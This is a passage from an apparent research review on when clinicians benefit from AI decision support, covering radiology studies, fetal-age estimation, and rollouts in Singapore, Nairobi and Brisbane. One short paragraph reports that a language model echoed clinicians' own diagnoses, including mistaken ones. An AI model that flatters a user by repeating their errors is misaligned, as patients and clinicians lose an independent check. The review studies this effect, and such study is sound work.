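Yu and colleagues analysed 140 of the radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions brought no improvement on average. Of these, 107 each read 60 patients' X-rays, half with AI and half without. The other 33 each read their 60 patients' X-rays both with and without AI, in sessions two weeks apart. The analysis covered the 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture, for which the AI, CheXpert, gave a probability.

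The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding on a scale from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues measured error as the difference between this estimate and the average probability given by the experiment's expert panel. To avoid mistaking chance for real differences, they moved each radiologist's measured effect towards the group average, and moved less certain measurements further. For example, if chance and real differences contribute equally to the spread in measured effects, an effect measured at 4 points above the average would be adjusted to 2 points above it.

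The remaining differences were still substantial.

| Measure, across the 15 findings | Range without AI | Range of changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error (0–100 scale) | 6.1 to 14.2 | 1.3 worse to 1.4 better |
| Sensitivity | 20.0% to 92.7% | 1.9 to 11.8 points higher |
| Specificity | 81.5% to 99.2% | 4.0 points lower to 3.1 points higher |

The range was wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Across all findings, the half of the radiologists who responded best to AI reduced their error by 0.47 points on average, and the other half increased theirs by 0.36. Sorting people by their results always produces a gap, so it means little that Yu and colleagues report this difference as highly significant. The differences that remained after the correction for chance are better evidence that the effect of AI varies between radiologists.

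In Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?*, a co-senior author of the study says that AI helps some radiologists and hurts others. The data support this as a description of the group, but they are much weaker evidence about any one radiologist, because each read only 60 patients' X-rays.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether survey answers from 136 of the radiologists predicted who would benefit. The answers covered whether a radiologist had more than six years' experience, specialised in chest imaging, or had used AI tools before. None of these predicted the benefit, alone or in combination. When the three were combined in one model, the radiologists predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07. The confidence intervals ran from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the study could have missed a moderate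 difference.

The AI's error was a better predictor of its effect on radiologists. When its probability was within 20 points of the experts' average, AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, AI increased their error by about 17 points. The measured effect of AI on a radiologist therefore depends partly on how many of its bad predictions she happens to see.

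Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and found a possible predictor that Yu and colleagues had not tested. It is the calibration of a radiologist's confidence in her own answers, as distinct from her trust in the AI. A radiologist who is on average 95% sure of her answers but right on only 90% of them has a calibration gap of 5 points. Martin measured accuracy as the share of findings that a radiologist and the experts agreed were present or absent, and AI raised it only from 90.1% to 90.6%.

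Among radiologists whose confidence was similarly calibrated, those who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Better calibrated radiologists also gained more than others of similar accuracy. Under Martin's model, AI would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points for a radiologist who is one standard deviation less accurate and better calibrated than average, and lower it by about 0.7 points for one who is one standard deviation more accurate and worse calibrated.

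This makes sense, since someone who knows how often she is wrong has more reason to listen to advice. But the evidence is fragile. Neither association was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists that probably resembles the sample of Yu and colleagues. The association with calibration was also not significant when Martin measured calibration differently, or in readings where the radiologists had the patient's clinical history, as they usually would in practice.

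### Ten sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied individual differences on a much smaller scale. Nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They first worked alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier images. At least a day passed between stages.

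The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 days when they also saw its explanations. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by adopting its estimates. Sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye, so they may have been more willing to defer to the model than they would be on a familiar task.

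Explanations reduced the error of six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The participants also differed greatly in how often they agreed with the model, meaning that their estimate fell within its two-week range. One agreed on 29% of images before seeing explanations and 37% afterwards, while two agreed on every image in both stages. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error increased by 4.4 days. This participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

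Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve (correlation 0.74). This suggests that people may notice when an explanation helps them, but ten participants are too few to be sure. Hospitals also cannot use this finding to decide in advance who should receive explanations.

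The study also introduced a measure of appropriate reliance for numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right or wrong. It compares the model's error with the participant's own first error:

- If the model is closer to the truth, moving towards its estimate is appropriate, and not doing so is under-reliance.
- If the model is no closer, moving towards its estimate is over-reliance, and not doing so is appropriate.

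For example, suppose the true age is 210 days, a sonographer first estimates 190 and the model estimates 205. Moving to 195 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 190 is under-reliance. By this measure, participants relied on the model appropriately for 66% of images when they saw only its estimates and 69% when they also saw explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With explanations, under-reliance was roughly twice as common as over-reliance.

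The measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a correct answer, but it ignores how far people move. It can also penalise an improvement. If a sonographer estimates 200 days, the model estimates 225 and the true age is 210, the sonographer is closer. Moving to 208 would cut her error from 10 days to 2, but the measure would count this as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assesses whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved. The weight of advice and the final error are therefore useful alongside it.

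### Experience, confidence, attitude and workload

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* is a review limited to studies with at least 30 clinicians.

| Characteristic | Effect on following the AI | Effect on performance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experience or training | Experts followed it less in 5 studies, with no clear difference in 5 | Similar gains in 9 studies, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
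| Confidence in one's own judgement | Less confident clinicians switched to the AI's answer more often in 2 studies | Not studied |
| Attitude to AI | Clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with it less in 2 studies, with no effect in 1 | Not studied |
| Time pressure | Clinicians relied on AI to make up for lost time in 1 study | AI restored the performance that a time limit had reduced in 1 study |

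Reviews of particular tasks also disagree about whether less experienced clinicians gain more from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that less experienced readers generally gained most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, which covers a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant gain for junior or senior radiologists. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* reports that sensitivity rose by 17 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against comparing the two figures because studies defined "junior" differently and the figure for senior readers came from a single study.

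The disagreement arises partly because job titles and years of practice are poor measures of skill. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents were slightly less sensitive than junior residents without AI (55% against 57%). AI raised the senior residents' sensitivity by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for junior residents and 2 for consultants. The consultants' gain was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval reached 6.4 points, so they may have gained as much as the junior residents. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a radiologist with 26 years' experience improved with AI, while one with 15 years' experience, who had been more accurate to begin with, did not.

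Counting studies for and against also makes them seem to disagree more than they do. A small study may find no significant difference between experts' and novices' gains only because it has too few participants, yet it is counted as showing that their gains are similar. Regression to the mean can create a false difference when researchers group readers by their score in the same test that measures their gains.

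The review offers a plausible way to reconcile the results. Experts tend to accept less AI advice, and whether this helps them depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases. A novice who is right in 60% would gain 20 percentage points by always following it, while an expert who is right in 90% would lose 10. Experts' greater scepticism may therefore be appropriate for the group as a whole, but a particular expert may be less accurate than the AI, and even an accurate one may reject correct advice.

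Clinicians who change more of their answers when they use AI do not necessarily improve. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents were more likely to give higher scores for the likelihood of cancer when they used AI, but AI had no significant overall effect on the categories that readers assigned. A positive attitude to AI may make a clinician accept more advice, both right and wrong, as it did among the dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues. Attitude therefore predicts reasonably well who will use a tool, but there is little evidence that it predicts who will benefit.

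Confidence may be more informative if researchers compare it with performance. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. This fits Martin's result. A questionnaire about confidence alone would not distinguish clinicians who are confident because they are usually right, and so have good reason to resist advice, from those who are confident but inaccurate.

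The evidence on workload is the most limited. The review's only study of time limits suggests that AI can compensate for haste, and the pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues relied more on AI when working against a countdown. Neither study shows how clinicians differ under a heavy workload, with interruptions and a queue of patients. Only 2 of the review's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

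Language models add another source of variation, because clinicians who write different things to a model may receive different advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after it received clinicians' reasoning. The model's later answers repeated more of the clinicians' own diagnoses and next steps for some clinicians and cases than for others. An image classifier shows every radiologist the same output for a given image, but a doctor who gains little from a language model may have received worse advice than her colleagues, perhaps because the model repeated her own mistake. Researchers therefore need to record what each doctor wrote and what the model replied before they attribute differences in benefit to the doctors' judgement.

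### Tailoring AI to the individual clinician

The evidence on what predicts whether a clinician will benefit from AI is too weak to justify using job title, years of practice or a questionnaire to decide who gets it, or which version they get. Giving AI only to junior radiologists, for example, would deny it to some senior radiologists who would benefit and give it to some junior ones whom it would mislead.

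Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to AI in a realistic simulation, with patients like those of the hospital, before deciding whether to provide it. This avoids the need to predict the response, but precise measurement takes many cases. If AI lowers a radiologist's sensitivity by 4 points and changes her verdict on 20% of cancers, she would have to read almost 1,000 cancers twice, once with AI and once without, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. Detecting a loss of 15 points would take only about 80 cancers, even if AI changed her verdict on 25% of them. Individual testing can therefore realistically identify a radiologist whom AI harms badly, but not sort a whole department into those who gain slightly and those who lose slightly.

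A second approach adapts how the AI presents its advice. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adjusting the assertiveness of the advice to the clinician's experience reduced errors. But they suggest it may be better to find explanations that most clinicians respond to similarly, for instance by linking them to diagnostic guidelines and training people to use them. A standard format is easier to test than many personal ones. However, hospitals should not pursue uniform responses for their own sake, since clinicians could all accept the same wrong answer. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, AI raised agreement among five clinicians from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was a good sign because the less experienced clinicians also became more accurate.

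A third approach tailors AI to the case instead of the clinician. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions improved radiologists' performance when they were uncertain and harmed it when they were confident. A hospital might therefore show the AI's output only to radiologists who say they are unsure. This would keep the AI from misleading confident radiologists who are right, but it would also remove a useful check on those who are wrong.

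Agarwal and colleagues examined a different arrangement, in which the AI's prediction determines whether the radiologist decides alone, the radiologist decides with AI, or the AI decides alone. In their analysis, the best policy gave most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, because radiologists were bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own assessments. If they combined them correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to radiologists with AI. The result applies to one AI from 2019 and to diagnoses of old X-rays, and legal and regulatory obstacles would prevent many hospitals from letting an AI decide alone. But the result suggests that helping radiologists use AI better could reduce the need to withhold it from them.

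Anyone tailoring AI to individual clinicians also has to distinguish between how much a clinician gains from AI and how well she performs. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate without AI usually remained more accurate with it. A radiologist whose sensitivity falls from 90% to 86% with AI still finds more cancers than a colleague whose sensitivity rises from 70% to 76%. The hospital should consider switching off her AI, but it would be a mistake to send her patients to the colleague because he gains more from AI.

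## How the workplace changes what an AI tool does

The same AI tool can help in one workplace and make no difference in another, even if the clinicians are equally skilled. Suppose a city clinic and a rural clinic both use a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. A radiologist reports the city clinic's X-rays within an hour, so its doctors gain little from seeing the program's result first. The rural clinic waits two days for a report, so a doctor there who suspects pneumonia can start antibiotics two days sooner if the program also detects it. If the rural clinic runs out of antibiotics, this benefit disappears, even though the program is just as accurate.

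Contextual fit is easier to check in parts than as a whole.

| Part of fit | What a hospital can check |
|---|---|
| Patients and input data | Whether the tool is accurate for local patients, with local equipment and records |
| Timing | Whether the output arrives before the clinician has decided |
| Recipient | Whether it reaches someone who understands it and has time to respond |
| Possible action | Whether that person can order the test, start the treatment or call someone who can |
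| Workload | How much reading and checking the tool adds, and what work it removes |
| Local rules | Whether the advice matches local guidelines and reporting duties |

### Task-technology fit and SEIPS

Researchers commonly use two frameworks to organise these parts. One is task-technology fit, a concept from information systems research, which is the extent to which a technology helps a person carry out their tasks. It depends on how well the task, the person and the technology match. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, used it to review 21 qualitative studies of clinicians and AI. They note that the framework's final outcome is performance rather than use. A hospital that only tries to increase use may make care worse, because clinicians may also follow more of the AI's wrong advice.

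The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model covers more of the workplace. Its second version describes healthcare as five interacting components: people, tasks, tools and technologies, organisation, and environment. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* applied it to emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and illustrates how the components interact. For example, poor training, an organisational problem, lowers trust in a tool, and a badly designed tool adds to clinicians' tasks.

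A researcher who uses task-technology fit to study a sepsis alert would ask whether the alert's score helps the nurse decide what to do next. A researcher using SEIPS would also look at how many patients the nurse has, whether a doctor is on call, and how many other alarms are sounding. Neither framework specifies how good the fit has to be or which problem to fix first, so they mainly help researchers avoid overlooking relevant factors.

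### Local patients, equipment and records

Clinicians often want proof that a tool works where they do. In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, 25 of 47 said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree. Some wanted evidence that the system had been thoroughly tested on their own site's mammography equipment. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted evidence that a tool worked "in our patients and in our hospital". These demands are reasonable because a tool's accuracy can change with the equipment and the patients, and the share of its alerts that are false depends on how common the disease is.

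A public clinic in Singapore did test its tool locally. In January 2025 it introduced Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which marks abnormalities on chest X-rays. If the tool classed an X-ray as normal, the doctor could act on it immediately, and a radiologist reported it by the following day. If the tool classed it as abnormal, a radiologist reported it the same day. Doctors could override either route. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors, half individually and half in groups.

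The clinic had lowered the tool's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormalities. In local validation at this threshold, the tool had a sensitivity of 93.2%, a specificity of 71.7% and a positive predictive value of 76.7%. These figures imply that about half of the test X-rays were abnormal and that the tool flagged about 61% of all the test X-rays. During ten weeks of use at the clinic, it flagged 70% of 587 X-rays.

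One possible reason is that a larger share of patients had abnormal X-rays at the clinic than in the test, about 64% if the tool's accuracy was unchanged. Another is that the tool flagged more of the normal X-rays than it had in the test. The clinic could check both by comparing the flags with the radiologists' reports, which it had for every patient. Either way, only 30% of the X-rays qualified for the faster route, which limited how much time the tool could save.

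*It depends* (2024), a design study in radiology, identifies four features of an AI tool that should vary with the workplace: what the tool does, which medical conditions it covers, its decision threshold, and how it explains its output. A threshold may suit one purpose better than another. Doctors in Singapore found their tool most useful for sending patients with normal X-rays home sooner, but they said it tended to report too many abnormalities, so many of them waited for the radiologist when it flagged something.

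Errors in recorded data can also make an AI tool less accurate. An emergency physician in the Emory study complained of "a lot of garbage" in recorded vital signs. A sepsis model that was accurate on carefully cleaned research data may do worse with a pulse reading from a loose sensor. A nurse at the bedside can see that the sensor is loose, but the model receives only the reading.

### Output that arrives too late

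Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had to work out when its AI tool should give advice. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for errors.

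An early version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that ran automatically. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell that the officer could open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer had to acknowledge before continuing.

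Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the officer finished typing in a particular field, such as the diagnosis. Without the green tick, officers waited in case a warning was still on its way.

Some problems appeared only in live use. Responses slowed when many clinics sent requests at once, and Penda's engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models, because a better answer is of little use if it arrives after the officer has moved on. An evaluation that measures only accuracy would not reveal this trade-off between speed and quality, though newer models may make it less severe.

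Other officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Faster software could not help them, because the AI had nothing to check until they wrote something. Penda coached them to write during the visit instead. Changing how clinicians work to suit a tool can be worthwhile, but a hospital should count that change as part of the effort of adopting the tool.

Late output created a different problem at a large public hospital in Brisbane. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) draws on 43 interviews with radiographers, trainee radiologists and consultants there about a commercial tool for chest CT scans. The interviews took place in the year before the tool was introduced, during its eight-week rollout, and in the year afterwards. Some people were interviewed more than once.

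One consultant held reports back for a few hours before signing them, in case the AI added something. Another had usually written the report before looking at the AI's output, and seldom changed it. Holding a report back delays it for the doctor waiting for it. Writing the report first has little downside and protects the radiologist from anchoring on the AI, but it helps only if she is willing to reconsider a finished report.

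### Who receives the output and what they can do

In Singapore, doctors who were confident in reading chest X-rays could act on the AI's output before the radiologist's report arrived. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the report, partly because they feared legal consequences if they and the AI were both wrong. The tool therefore saved the most time for the confident doctors, who needed less help reading the X-rays. A hospital hoping to support inexperienced staff could miss this if it looked only at average time saved.

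The potential benefit was also small for most doctors. One doctor estimated that they saw about forty patients a day and ordered two chest X-rays. Radiologists usually reported within about an hour, but could take two or three hours on busy days. Another doctor pointed out that patients were often waiting for a doctor rather than for an X-ray report. Several doctors thought that radiologists had been reporting faster since the programme began, but Kuang and colleagues did not measure this.

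Even an output that reaches the right person in time may not tell them what to do. In one of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, an emergency physician said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis risk score because it did not help them decide what to do next. In another, the developers replaced percentages with three risk levels soon after introducing the tool, and clinicians found the levels easier to act on. Clinicians were generally more positive about tools that recommended a particular dose, test or treatment.

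That preference shows what clinicians find useful, but not what improves care, since a specific recommendation can be wrong. Only 8 of the 21 studies concerned tools in clinical use, and most of the others used test cases. The review also left out tools for images and text. Its most useful observation may be that clinicians who disregard a prediction sometimes still order another test or consult a colleague because of the prediction. This supports Sivaraman and colleagues' objection to recording only whether clinicians accept or reject a tool's advice.

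### Extra work and local rules

The Brisbane tool added images to each scan, and radiologists had to scroll through them. They also complained about false marks, including one that circled faeces in the bowel. If a tool marks ten spots on each scan and each takes 15 seconds to check, a radiologist who reads 24 scans a day spends an hour checking marks. To justify that time, the tool has to save more than an hour elsewhere or find enough additional disease.

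A professional norm made the extra work harder to avoid. One consultant said that radiologists feel obliged, for legal reasons, to comment on anything that appears on the screen. Another said that reporting every dot in the chest would produce ten pages that nobody would read. Radiologists in this department saw a risk in ignoring extra marks, which a developer might assume they could safely ignore.

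Naicker and colleagues counted 56 barriers in 16 interviews before the rollout, 55 in 9 interviews during it and 82 in 18 interviews afterwards. The number of barriers per interview therefore rose from 3.5 to 6.1 during the rollout and then fell to 4.6. Before the rollout, nearly half of the barriers were organisational, such as poor training and planning, whereas during and after it at least half were technical, such as inaccurate output and poor integration with other software.

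Penda found it hard to decide which omissions deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, because an officer needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. But the AI also raised red alerts for missing details of the patient's history. These alerts were medically reasonable, but officers would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the AI from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer, and added Kenyan guidelines and its own care protocols to the model's instructions.

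Workload also mattered in the Emory survey, in which 57 clinicians rated six factors for introducing AI. Avoiding disruption to their workflow had the highest average rating, 4.47 out of 5, slightly above better patient outcomes at 4.35. The difference is too small to show that they cared more about convenience than about patients, and a clinician with several unstable patients may see disruption as a danger to those patients.

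### Active rollout in the Nairobi clinics

Korom and colleagues compared 57 officers who had AI Consult with 49 who did not, at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Their analysis covered 39,849 visits. For officers without the tool, the AI checked the notes in the background but displayed nothing, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised.

At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups were "left in red", meaning that the AI's last check still found a serious problem, so displaying the alerts had made little difference. Penda then began what it called active deployment. Experienced colleagues coached officers at each clinic, managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care, and each officer learned how their own rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and remained about 40% among the others.

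Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and officers may have improved with practice, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to coaching. Independent physicians who read a sample of the notes found 4% fewer treatment errors with the tool in the first month and 13% fewer in the main period, from March onward. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

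The share left in red is also an imperfect target, because it measures whether the officer eventually cleared the AI's alert. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and in 21% where it was left in green. The colour was informative, but physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red. An officer whose manager ranks them on clearing red alerts has some reason to abandon a correct diagnosis, or to reword the notes until the alert disappears. By the end, at least a tenth of the officers with the tool left no visits in red, which could reflect excellent care or complete deference to the tool.

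Officers with the tool also seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the AI flagged them. The share of visits in which the AI's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among these officers, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. The physicians judged only what officers had written, so better notes could have made care look better than it was.

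A later randomised trial, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

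Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore neither showed that AI Consult prevented treatment failure nor ruled out a worthwhile benefit. Failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

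The experts judged that officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing, malaria treatment, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The diabetes figures suggest one reason why advice may not lead to better care. Officers in both groups classed about half of the eligible patients as at risk, but only 5% to 6% of those at risk were tested for diabetes. Even a tool that identified risk perfectly would have achieved little unless more of these patients were tested.

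Officers also followed much of the advice only in part. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's responses that came with a red alert and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 cases, which must include many where officers followed part of it. However, the experts judged from records and may not have known when a patient could not afford a test or refused a referral.

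Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes an infant whose heart murmur a clinical officer in Nairobi said she would have missed "on any other day" without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart problem and started treatment. A child like this might have seemed well two weeks later even if nobody had heard the murmur, but one case cannot show how often AI Consult helps in this way.

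The result may not apply to other countries. The University of Birmingham quotes a warning that researchers still need to test the tool in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high. The benefit could be smaller there because clinicians make fewer errors, or larger if patients can more easily get the tests and treatments the AI suggests.

### How fit shapes trust

Staff judge a tool largely by what it does for them during their own work. Before the Brisbane rollout, one trainee thought it would be "almost negligent" not to look at the AI's output. After a year of use, a consultant compared the tool to a trainee with clever ideas that were all wrong. Some technical faults had improved by then, but early false alarms and poor communication still affected how staff saw the tool. Others had found a limited use for it in checking their own list of lung nodules against the AI's.

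The tool's value also depended on staffing and workload. During the rollout, a trainee said it was useful for deciding which scans to read first when there was a backlog. But staffing improved and the backlog shrank, so prioritising scans mattered less. A hospital that bought the tool to clear a backlog would have had reason to reconsider, even if the tool was still as accurate.

Clinicians may also want AI advice most for the decisions on which they trust it least. The Emory clinicians were less willing to trust AI for critically ill patients than for stable ones. But when five of them worked through a case of septic shock, they saw little need for AI advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, which standard protocols already cover. They were more open to it for later, harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure. Five people discussing a hypothetical patient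 cannot establish this pattern, and the 11 clinicians the researchers interviewed saw only mock alerts.

Doctors sometimes trust an AI tool for reasons that are weak evidence of its reliability. In Singapore, doctors gained confidence when the AI agreed with their own reading, but both could have been wrong. Agreement with the radiologist's later report is better evidence. Some doctors also took their institution's support as a sign that someone had checked the tool thoroughly. That was true in this clinic, but doctors elsewhere could assume the same about a tool that nobody had tested locally.

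Browne, Bakker and colleagues argue in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022) that trust begins to form long before a clinician sees the first output. They describe how the developers of the Sepsis Watch programme held monthly meetings with emergency department leaders and trained the nurses who would be its main users. After a month of use, the team presented feedback to the committee overseeing the project and made several changes to the workflow. The developers attributed trust more to relationships than to technical features.

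Good relationships make nurses more likely to report problems and someone more likely to fix them, so they can improve a tool's fit with the workplace as well as staff's trust in it. But staff may also trust a tool because they like the people who built it. Meetings are more likely to produce calibrated trust if developers discuss the tool's errors on local patients as well as its successes. Training also helps calibrate trust. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, and 12 named lack of trust.

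### Questions for a vendor

In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) imagine a company offering a hospital a tool that recognises deteriorating patients. The company can point to published accuracy results, regulatory approval and customers at other hospitals. It offers a first-year discount and promises that clinicians will make the final decision. Habli and his colleagues want clinicians to replace three common questions about the technology with questions about the whole system.

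| Question about the technology | Question about the system |
|---|---|
| How can AI replace people? | How can AI help people perform better? |
| How can we be confident that the AI is safe? | How can we be confident that using it is safe? |
| How can a person make sure that the AI's decisions are safe? | How can people and AI make decisions safely together? |

Habli and colleagues illustrate the question about helping people with the example of ambulance call handlers, who miss more than a quarter of cardiac arrests. Developers have built AI that tries to recognise a cardiac arrest from the call. It is highly accurate in tests but has not clearly improved results in practice. Habli and colleagues suggest starting from what call handlers find difficult. If the caller is distressed or the line is poor, software that makes the speech clearer might help more than a second opinion on the diagnosis.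 This proposal is untested, but it shows how the question can lead to a different product.

To decide how to use an AI tool safely, a hospital needs to find out where its present care fails. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, existing systems identify 80 of them, and staff treat 50 of those in time. If a better tool identified 90 and staff responded to the same share of alerts, they would treat about 56 in time. If the hospital kept its existing systems but staff treated 80% of the identified patients in time, that number would be 64. More nurses at night or a clearer rule for calling a senior doctor might therefore help more patients than the new tool.

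The question about joint decisions concerns the promise that a clinician will always decide. A clinician who checks every output thoroughly repeats much of the work the AI was meant to save, while one who checks less has to rely on the tool's general record. Habli and his colleagues suggest that some tools could instead handle only the cases where their decisions are demonstrably safe and leave the rest entirely to clinicians. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a similar division of cases for chest X-rays. Both approaches require someone to show first that the AI can identify the cases it handles safely.

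A vendor can answer only some of these questions. It can report how accurate its tool is at other hospitals, which groups of patients are missing from its data, and how many alerts each nurse gets per shift. The hospital has to answer the rest, such as how long a nurse waits for a doctor at three in the morning and what the nurse may do in the meantime.

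## What explanations, timing, training and checklists do to reliance

A hospital can change how clinicians use an AI tool without changing the tool's accuracy. It can choose a version that shows an explanation or a confidence level, ask clinicians to form their own opinion before they see the AI's advice, train them, or give them a checklist. These measures aim at appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians accept more of the right advice and reject more of the wrong advice. If a measure leads them to accept more of both, it has only made the AI more persuasive.

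A display can help patients even if it only persuades clinicians to follow the AI more often. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and a new display makes her switch to the AI's answer in ten more of them, regardless of who is right. If the AI is right in 70 of the 100, she can expect to correct seven errors and introduce three. If it is right in only 40, she can expect to correct four and introduce six, though she might find the display just as convincing.

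### What a heat map and a feature list show

A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. If the AI reports pneumonia and the brightest patch lies over a cloudy area of lung, the radiologist knows where to look. If the patch lies over a pacemaker, she has good reason to doubt the output. But even when the patch is in the right place, she can't tell from it whether the AI has mistaken an old scar for an infection.

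A feature list serves a similar purpose for a score that comes from a patient's record, ranking the inputs by how much each contributed. For the man with suspected sepsis, the list might begin with his breathing rate, which the nurse could check by counting his breaths again.

The list of factors describes the model's calculation, not the cause of the illness, and different methods can produce different lists for the same output. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive care clinicians two lists for the same correct alert about a deteriorating patient. The vital sign that had triggered the alarm was the top factor in one list but was not among the three factors in the other. Most clinicians didn't mind, because they would have examined the patient anyway.

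Other explanations show similar past cases, describe how the model works in general, or state what would have to be different for the output to change.

### Explanations and trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) reviews ten studies published by March 2023 that tested whether explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five studies and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

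Trust is also the wrong outcome for judging a remedy. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but a specialist with more trust may accept more wrong output as well as more right output. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), for example, six radiology experts considered a model's explanations helpful but tended to over-rely on the model when it provided them.

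Clinicians often say they trust AI more when its reasoning matches their own, as did 12 of the 14 interviewed by Rahman and colleagues. Measured trust may depend much less on this match. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured the overlap between the features that clinicians and an AI used to reach the same diagnosis. The correlation between this overlap and the clinicians' trust was only 0.09.

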